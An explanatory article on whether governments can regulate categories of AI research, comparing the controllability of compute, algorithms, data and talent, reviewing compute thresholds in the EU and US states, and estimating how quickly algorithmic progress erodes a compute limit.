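# Regulating AI research by category: why algorithmic progress is harder to control than compute

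## What AI progress depends on and what regulators can control

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of finding, testing and applying methods for building computer systems that do tasks which otherwise take human intelligence. Regulating it by category means banning, licensing or monitoring some kinds of research and leaving the rest alone. Governments already regulate the specialised chips that do the calculations for AI, because chips are physical goods that officials can find, count and withhold. Better methods of using those chips are ideas, which their discoverers can publish, employees can leak and other laboratories can find independently. People disagree about whether governments can control methods as they control chips, and those on different sides often mean different things by "AI research".

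### Compute, algorithms and data

Progress in AI depends on three inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Algorithms are the procedures that computers follow, including a model's structure and training method. Data is what a model learns from, such as text, images and, increasingly, text written by other AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds human expertise, since people have to produce all three inputs and combine them.

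Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The model weights are mainly the numbers that record those strengths, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A training run sets the weights. The developer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so which models count as frontier changes as the field advances.

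Engineers give the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of the run is the total number of them. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. A formula in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converts such totals into chips and money:

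chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has a peak of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 94 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 50,000 chips. Renting the chips at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour costs between $140 million and $280 million.

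The effect of compute alone is easiest to see when a model is not retrained. Bengio and colleagues show that a model named s1 scored substantially higher on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions when it had more computing time for each answer. A tenfold increase in training compute also tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, and it has held from small research models up to the frontier, but it is based on observation and may break down at larger scales. Better scores also do not always bring commercial success. OpenAI discontinued its model GPT-4.5 although the technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

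One example of a training algorithm is the optimizer, the rule that decides how far to move each weight after each batch of examples. A common choice is AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats the weights of a layer as one table of numbers and evens out the adjustment across it. *Muon* (2025) reports experiments in which models trained with the new optimizer reached any given level of error with 48–52% of the FLOP that AdamW required. An improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability is called algorithmic progress.

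However, halving the FLOP does not necessarily halve the training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on two language models and two image models, none at large scale. Muon did better on the image models and AdamW on the language models when measured by training time. Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time.

Better data can also raise capability. One way to get it that takes little compute is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who obtained highly capable models by briefly training existing ones on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems. In an older case reported by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with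 3% of the teacher's training compute. Because distillation needs a teacher, it spreads existing capability and cannot directly advance the frontier.

Algorithms and data are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, and a cleaner dataset reduces that compute just as a better optimizer does. In its newsletter, Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured gain may come from better data, though the author is "not yet totally convinced" that the numbers add up. If so, a rule that restricts only new training algorithms would miss much of what people call algorithmic progress.

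### The work that people call AI research

At least seven activities go under the name.

| Activity | What it produces | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Papers with proofs and analyses | Academics and company researchers, some of them outside AI |
| Published techniques | Papers and public code | Universities, companies, independent programmers |
| Unpublished methods | Know-how and internal code | Technical staff at AI companies |
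| Small experiments | Measurements that show whether an idea deserves a larger test | Anyone with a few suitable chips |
| Large training runs | A trained model | Companies with large compute budgets |
| Chip design | Plans from which a factory makes chips | Chip companies and some AI developers |
| Release of model weights | A file that anyone can download | Developers of open-weight models |

The rows overlap. The same experiment can produce an unpublished method or a published technique, depending on whether the discoverer or their employer publishes the result.

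The optimizer Muon passed through most of the table within about two years. Its central step, the Newton–Schulz iteration, is a procedure from numerical mathematics that is decades older than language models. Programmers made it into an optimizer in the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes one track in which the organisers fix the data and the design of a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and try to reach a target error in as few steps as possible. A statistical check guards against lucky runs. The blogger varunneal reports that the record in the main contest has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes. Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, regards such contests as better evidence than papers,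 because authors can publish good-looking results for an optimizer that does not work.

Large developers then adopted Muon, first for the Chinese language models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, later used it for most parts of its V4 series. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), cites faster convergence and steadier training as the reasons. It also includes the full algorithm and DeepSeek's settings, so the public literature on a technique from a hobbyist contest now includes what a large company learned from using it.

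Other methods are known only inside the company that found them. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how developers build most advanced models, and that firms sometimes withhold details to protect trade secrets. This private knowledge is partly in a firm's code and partly in the judgement of its staff, who remember which ideas failed. Few people have such expertise. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development. The count ranges from thousands, including only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, including every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company.

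Developers do a good deal of work at scales larger than a speedrun before the final training run, which produces the version that the company releases. This work includes trial runs at various scales, known in the industry as "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the margins of error are wide. The figures also measure dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to get fewer FLOP per dollar. Still, they show that a rule covering only final runs can miss most of this spending. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute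 above which a legal duty or ban applies, and people who discuss thresholds often have only the final run in mind.

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although its final training run probably used less compute. Epoch AI says GPT-5 probably used more compute in total, counting experiments. It also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, far more than a university or a speedrun entrant could spend.

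Some proposals for research restrictions include chip design, even though it produces no AI models, because a better chip lowers the cost of every training run, whatever the algorithm. Engineers at companies such as Nvidia and Google design the circuits with specialised software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, and a handful of manufacturers, including TSMC and Samsung, make the most advanced chips.

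Releasing weights is an act of distribution that follows training. Once the developer puts an open-weight model online, nobody can recall the copies. Release belongs on the list because others can then study the model, retrain it for new purposes or distil it without paying for the original training run.

### Motives for control and the main objection

Governments consider controls on AI research for two main reasons. One is to slow or halt development that might prove dangerous. Some researchers fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, works from a draft international agreement that he and colleagues wrote in 2025 to prevent its premature creation. The draft restricts research as well as chips, on the grounds that progress would continue through algorithms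 and data if states limited only compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a government that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research, ideally narrow ones aimed at work that raises general capabilities. It also acknowledges that such restrictions may be hard to enforce and to verify between countries.

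The case for a halt rests on evidence that is still uneven. Bengio and colleagues find robust data on some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for risks that future capabilities may bring. They call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma" because early action may turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

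The other reason is to keep a lead over rivals, especially in military capability. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes the purpose of such controls as slowing adversaries' technological advance by denying them the most advanced compute. The same purpose gives governments a reason to care about algorithms, since a rival that is short of chips has the most to gain from algorithms that need fewer of them.

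A rule that helps to halt AI research may work against a rule that helps one country keep its lead. A halt has to bind every capable country, including the one that proposes it, and each signatory needs some way to check on the rest. A government that seeks a lead wants its own laboratories to continue their research and keep the results at home. Governments with either aim might favour less publication, but secrecy that protects a lead also makes it harder for other countries to tell whether the research has stopped.

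Opponents mainly object that banning categories of research would harm science and free expression. The methods behind frontier models often come from research with other aims. The Transformer, the design behind most leading general-purpose models, began in 2017 as work on machine translation and later improved speech and image recognition. A ban on research into general model designs would have covered that work too, and no regulator could have known what would be lost. The free expression objection is that papers and public code communicate ideas, so a state that forbids publishing them restrains speech before anyone has misused it. Under the draft agreement that Scher discusses, penalties could plausibly include prison.

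*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, considers compute a promising point for regulation but warns that even here, intrusive measures can infringe civil liberties, expose private and commercial information, and concentrate power in regulators and large companies. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train. A compute limit low enough to stop a dangerous specialised model of that size would also stop harmless ones. The paper therefore proposes exempting small-scale computing from the controls. A regulator of algorithms could not easily do the same, because an optimizer like Muon starts out in the small experiments that the exemption would protect.

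## Testing whether a kind of research can be controlled

Before drafting a rule for some kind of AI research, a regulator needs to know whether anyone could enforce it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and co-authors, gives four properties that make compute suitable for regulation. Compute is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it), and quantifiable, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. The paper presents these properties as reasons to regulate compute, but a regulator can also use them to test any other activity that a rule might cover.

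### The four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment in one place. Tens of thousands of chips together draw dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of US households. The buildings can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and their owners need permits and a power supply before training starts. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

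Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result holds for cooperative cloud companies, but nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work.

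Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip decides who uses it, and can remove an intruder by cutting the network connection or the power. Most AI developers rent their chips, and the main suppliers outside China are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a government can restrict access through these companies as well as through chip sales. Exclusion across borders is less reliable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped to provide restricted chips to China. Ansari observes that US export controls alone do not let officials check where a chip goes after its sale, or whether a restricted buyer rents the same computing power through the cloud.

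Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up each type's speed, memory and communication bandwidth. They can then calculate the largest training run the chips could complete in a given time, and check a developer's claims about a particular run against it. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record FLOP, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner who wants to falsify the record.

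Several steps in the chip supply chain depend on one or two firms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites estimates that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. In 2020, TSMC, in Taiwan, had about 90% of the contract market for making the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Both companies print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the pattern onto silicon using light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government that can stop their export can therefore limit how many advanced chips a rival can make, as well as how many it can buy.

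These market shares are several years old, and the concentration may not last. In 2023, an advanced Chinese-made chip appeared in Huawei phones. Some observers concluded that export controls were speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips, while others replied that those efforts had begun long before the controls. In April 2026, Ansari still treats chip manufacturing as concentrated but warns that governments have less and less time to take advantage of this.

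### Applying the tests to AI research

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates compute high on all four properties. It rates algorithms low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two. But "algorithms" includes both secret methods inside companies and published papers, which pose different problems, so the table below uses narrower categories. The ratings for chips come directly from the paper, and the others are judgements based on the same tests.

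| Activity or input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High | High |
| Large training runs | High for the site, medium for its purpose | High, by withholding chips | High, if developers report honestly | High: few companies can pay for them |
| Small experiments | Low | Low: many people have suitable chips | Medium: FLOP are countable but do not show an experiment's value | Low |
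| Unpublished methods | Low | Medium, while staff keep the secret | Low for outsiders | Medium: mostly leading developers |
| Published techniques | High for the publication, low for its use | Very low | Medium: others can test how much compute a technique saves | Low |
| Theory | Low until publication | Very low | Low | Low |

Large training runs are the easiest to control because they require large numbers of chips. Unpublished methods are the next easiest, since a government at least knows which companies are likely to have them. Frontier developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. This secrecy makes leaks less likely, but it also gives officials less information.

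A regulator could try to control researchers instead of their methods. The paper rates talent medium on three properties and low on quantifiability. Citation counts measure a scientist's ability poorly, partly because they favour older researchers. Privacy and freedom of association also limit how far a democratic government may track researchers or direct their work, although it can influence where they work through visas and research funding.

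### Why information is hard to control

Many laboratories can use the same method at once, whereas only one can use a given chip at a time, and copying a method costs almost nothing. Nobody can reliably undo publication, because people who have downloaded a paper can keep sharing it after a website removes it. Governments restrict information mainly through intellectual property law, contracts and criminal law, which all work less well across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that restrictions on information may mainly hold back people who obey the law, while foreign developers and criminals carry on.

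Keeping a method secret avoids the problem of copies, but other people can still find the same idea. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method equivalent to what is now called RSA encryption, and the agency kept it secret. Nobody leaked it, but Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently four years later and published it.

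What employees know about a company's efficiency gains also tends to spread, as the policy writer Dean Ball notes in his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. A government that withholds a chip can expect the buyer to remain without it, but withholding a method only delays its spread, and the government may not know for how long.

### The chips behind a training run and an experiment

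Small experiments are hard to control for a different reason. They do need chips, but very few. Suppose that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is about 40% of its peak speed. The number of chips for a run is then:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × seconds available)

One chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP takes 8 chips about 3.6 days.

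An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts. The table below uses that figure for power and leaves out networking between servers, storage and cooling. Renting costs $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

| Size of run | H100 chips and time | Power of the servers | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 for 90 days | 410 megawatts | $1.0–2.1 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 for 90 days | 41 megawatts | $100–210 million |
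| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 for 90 days | 4.1 megawatts | $10–21 million |
| 10²³ FLOP | 32 for 90 days | 41 kilowatts | $100,000–210,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 8 for 3.6 days | 10 kilowatts | $1,000–2,100 |

The smallest experiment fits on one server, and a university or an individual could rent the chips for the price of a laptop. Satellite images and electricity records would not reveal it. Export controls on advanced chips may not affect it either, because the 2022 US rules made exceptions for consumer chips, such as gaming chips, which keep getting more powerful.

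Compute is therefore easier to control only when developers use large amounts of it. A regulator who sets a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP can look for sites with tens of megawatts of power. At 10²³ FLOP, the regulator would be looking for four servers and would depend almost entirely on developers to report themselves.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union and California both have compute thresholds in force. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In March 2024, the threshold covered three or four models, including GPT-4, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). The Act allows the figure to be changed but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

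California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

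Other states have followed. According to Tam's *United States*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

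The United States has had no federal threshold since January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. That order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size has about 100,000 H100s, measured by peak speed, which is roughly three times as many as a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. A developer could therefore have crossed the model threshold without crossing the cluster threshold, which suggests that a regulator should calculate the two together.

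Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

The EU and Californian thresholds trigger duties to assess, publish or report, but neither bans a training run. Both also depend on developers being honest. Ansari reviews the EU Act, the former US order and the UK's voluntary testing arrangements, and finds no independent technical means of checking that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

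### What a count of training FLOP leaves out

Even an accurate count of training compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. The usual method adds the compute from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, to the compute from post-training, which refines the model. Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, says pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. At that time, more compute meant a larger model trained on more data, and usually a more capable one.

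Reasoning training has weakened that relationship. It is a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on a test of doctoral-level science questions and 95% on difficult mathematics problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1-high was based on GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when it ran. Still, DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed a similar jump, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

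A simple sum counts each FLOP of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pre-training, so two models with equal totals can differ widely in ability. The sum may also omit some compute entirely. A full account of distillation would include training the teacher, generating its outputs, and training the student, but rules typically count only the student's training. Meta made its small and medium Llama 4 models by distilling a larger one called Behemoth, and the practice is increasingly common among frontier developers. If a student needed 3% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher, as the much older DistilBERT did, its own run would use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and the Californian threshold.

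Rules differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by other models. The EU Act counts it, and the Biden order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this compute came to about 25% of the pre-training budget. Neither approach is easy to apply to newer practices. The developers of Kimi K2, for instance, used models to create whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Developers also train separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A company may generate millions of answers to build one, and Epoch AI finds that the existing rules do not count this work.

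Capability also depends on what happens after training. A developer or a customer can give a finished model more computing time for each answer, or connect it to a web browser and programming tools. Anthropic's Claude Code turns a general model into a much stronger programming assistant in this way. The training compute stays the same, so a threshold based on it does not measure the added capability.

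Ball objects in Hyperdimensional that a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because compute is a cost. By contrast, some laws apply stricter rules to larger companies, as US banking law does, but companies generally want to grow anyway. Ball argues that regulators are then left with two poor options. If they keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, they cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave the threshold unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry.

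Events in 2026 weakened part of Ball's case. He had opposed broad oversight partly because advanced AI had caused no obvious harm, but CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) refers to high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. His point about efficiency has held up better. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these included some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

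These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot easily check them because competitors rarely publish theirs. But the figures do not obviously serve Anthropic's interests. The company has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, and McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he thinks it could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. He puts leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about the numbers if frontier developers differ greatly in efficiency. A single threshold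 would then cover an inefficient developer but miss an efficient one with an equally capable model.

The burden on small developers is probably limited. Renting H100s for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs at least $10 million, which rules out hobbyists and most universities but not a well-funded start-up. A law can protect start-ups by reserving its heavier duties for companies that earn more than a set amount, as California's revenue test does.

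Ansari cites researchers who make the opposite proposal, to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the compute used for frontier models has grown so quickly. Both proposals respond to real changes. As developers spend more on compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional. Improved methods also allow more exceptional models to stay below it.

### Thresholds as a first filter

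Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these objections, but reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI argues that compute suits this purpose because developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure is roughly comparable across organisations. Capability tests are more informative, but they cannot be run before the model exists.

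Heim and colleagues add that a threshold does not need to be lowered every time a capability can be reached with less compute. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers with a great deal of compute. A regulator mainly worried about the newest capabilities can concentrate on those developers. The argument is less helpful for a capability that is dangerous in itself, because smaller developers will reach it later with less compute.

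This reply is convincing if the threshold is low enough and the requirements for models above it are useful. Missing a dangerous model, so that nobody is required to examine it, is usually worse than making the developer of a harmless one do some extra testing and paperwork. This favours a lower threshold with light initial duties. McCandlish's figures strengthen the case for lowering it, since they suggest that 10²⁶ FLOP is already too high to catch every frontier model.

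A regulator can also add filters that do not depend on the size of a single run. Epoch AI suggests capability tests and rules for whole organisations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. CalMatters reports that the recommendations, which are not yet law, would also make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This would reveal some of the spending on experiments, even when no single experiment is large.

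The filter argument applies to a reporting threshold but not to a ban. After a developer reports a model, officials can examine it and correct a mistake. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP has no such second stage, and it gives developers a strong reason to work on methods the count leaves out. They could distil an existing model, train a reward model separately or give a smaller model more compute at inference, all without breaking the rule.

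## Estimating how long a compute limit holds

A compute threshold is fixed in law, but the compute needed for any given capability falls as methods improve. How long a limit keeps a capability out of reach depends on how much compute the capability takes today, how fast that amount is falling, and how much compute the rule still allows. The rate of decline is the hardest of the three to establish. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, where 3× means the same capability needs a third as much compute after one year.

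### How researchers measure the rate

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need to know how much compute was used to train each of many models, how well each performs, and when each came out. Good data is scarce because developers often keep the compute secret and most tests become too easy for new models within a few years. Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate a yearly rate from the available data.

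One way to estimate how long a compute limit holds is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reach it, and track how their training compute falls over time. Few models perform at any one level, so a single unusual pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took about a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Researchers can set such cases aside and take the median of many trends, but each trend is still based on a handful of models.

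The other way is to fit one equation to all the models at once. A simplified version is:

score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + c × year of release

Here b is the number of points that a model gains from ten times more compute, and c is the number it gains from a year of better methods at the same compute. The yearly rate, g, is then:

g = 10^(c/b)

Suppose ten times more compute raises a model's score by 10 points, and a year of better methods raises it by 5. A year of better methods then has the same effect as using 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute, so developers need about 3.2 times less compute each year to reach the same score.

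This approach uses more of the data, but its accuracy depends on the equation. The equation above assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly untrue. The researcher who wrote the Epoch AI article made the same assumption in an earlier paper, and he acknowledges a criticism by another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper found.

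### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI lists four main estimates: two by Ho and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Scher. All four mostly measure pre-training.

| Study | Yearly fall in compute for equal performance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50×, depending on the family of models |
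| Scher, 2025 | 16× (median) | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× |

The choice of method accounts for some of the spread. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study got 6× from its main approach, 20× from a different statistical fit and about 10× from direct comparisons of models. The studies also differ in scope, since the 2024 paper covers only pre-training, while the three later ones include some of the gains from post-training. None of them captures post-training fully, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Developers can also tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

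Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Later developers have an advantage because they can distil that first model.

One comparison gives a rough check on these numbers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which is several years older, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from this and similar comparisons. The author's best guess, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

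Rates this high are difficult to explain by new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at 10× a year the later model would be about a million times more efficient. Their designs differ, but not obviously by enough to explain a gain that large. Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI summarises, thinks most of the gain came from data. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, which is hard to square with this explanation.

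A compute limit that stops large training runs but allows the use of existing models leaves in place the efficiency gains that come from better training data. A small developer can copy a good dataset, and a strong model can keep producing training examples for as long as people are allowed to use it. This helps much less with a capability that no model has reached, since no existing model can provide examples of it. The catch-up rates of 16× or more therefore suit estimates of when a small group could reproduce today's best model. A lower rate is probably the better guide for a model more capable than any that exists.

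Another recent estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts efficiency progress at about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×, but it mostly measures inference, the running of a finished model. Its main component uses the prices of open-weight models to work out how fast the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, which comes to a little over 3× a year. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates based on training. An inference rate helps to judge how many copies of a model a small group of chips could run, but not when those chips could train one. Tadepalli also notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress disagree by a factor of ten.

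### From a yearly rate to a date

If the rate is constant, the compute needed for a capability after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

C₀ is the compute that the capability takes today. A limit stops working for that capability when C(t) falls to L, the largest amount of compute that someone can use without officials finding out or stepping in. Solving for t gives:

t = log(C₀ / L) / log(g)

*Is a pause enforceable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that every enforcement policy has a "breakdown point", a size below which training runs can't be policed.

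Suppose a rule lets anyone own as many as 16 H100s without monitoring. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, 16 of them supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. A capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today needs 500 times as much. The table gives the time until that requirement falls to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the extra time a regulator would gain by making L ten times smaller.

| Yearly rate | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years gained if L is ten times smaller |
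|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 0.6 |

These are the dates on which a year-long run could start, so the finished model would arrive a year later. At the Epoch AI author's best guess of 10× a year, the run could start after 2.7 years. His 80% range of 2× to 50× a year gives 9 years at the slow end and 1.6 at the fast end. A regulator who is unsure of the rate can make the limit stricter to be safe, but this adds the least time when progress is fast.

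### Assumptions behind the dates

The most important assumption is that the rate stays constant after the limit takes effect. Past rates come from a period when AI companies were growing very quickly. Tadepalli estimates the growth in research staff at leading laboratories at about 2.4 times a year, and models efficiency as the result of all the research done so far, so that each further gain takes more work than the last. Under this model, if a limit froze staff numbers, a rate of 3× would fall to about 2.2× in the first year and 1.4× in the third. Losing compute for experiments might reduce it further.

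The rate of algorithmic progress could also rise. Developers barred from training larger models have more reason to look for efficiency gains, and AI systems may take over part of the research. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At 3× a year, a jump of that size equals 1.8 years of ordinary progress and would shorten the worked case from 5.7 years to 3.9, possibly with little warning.

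The formula also assumes that a method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some methods help more at large scale. For those methods, a rate measured on frontier models is too high for a run on 16 chips.

L may not stay fixed either. Ten owners of 16 chips each could train one model together over the internet, which would give them ten times the compute and shorten the 3× estimate by 2.1 years. Frontier companies and smaller groups both publish research on this kind of distributed training. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. It warns that a competent group might hide its traffic, and that a lower size limit makes tracking more intrusive.

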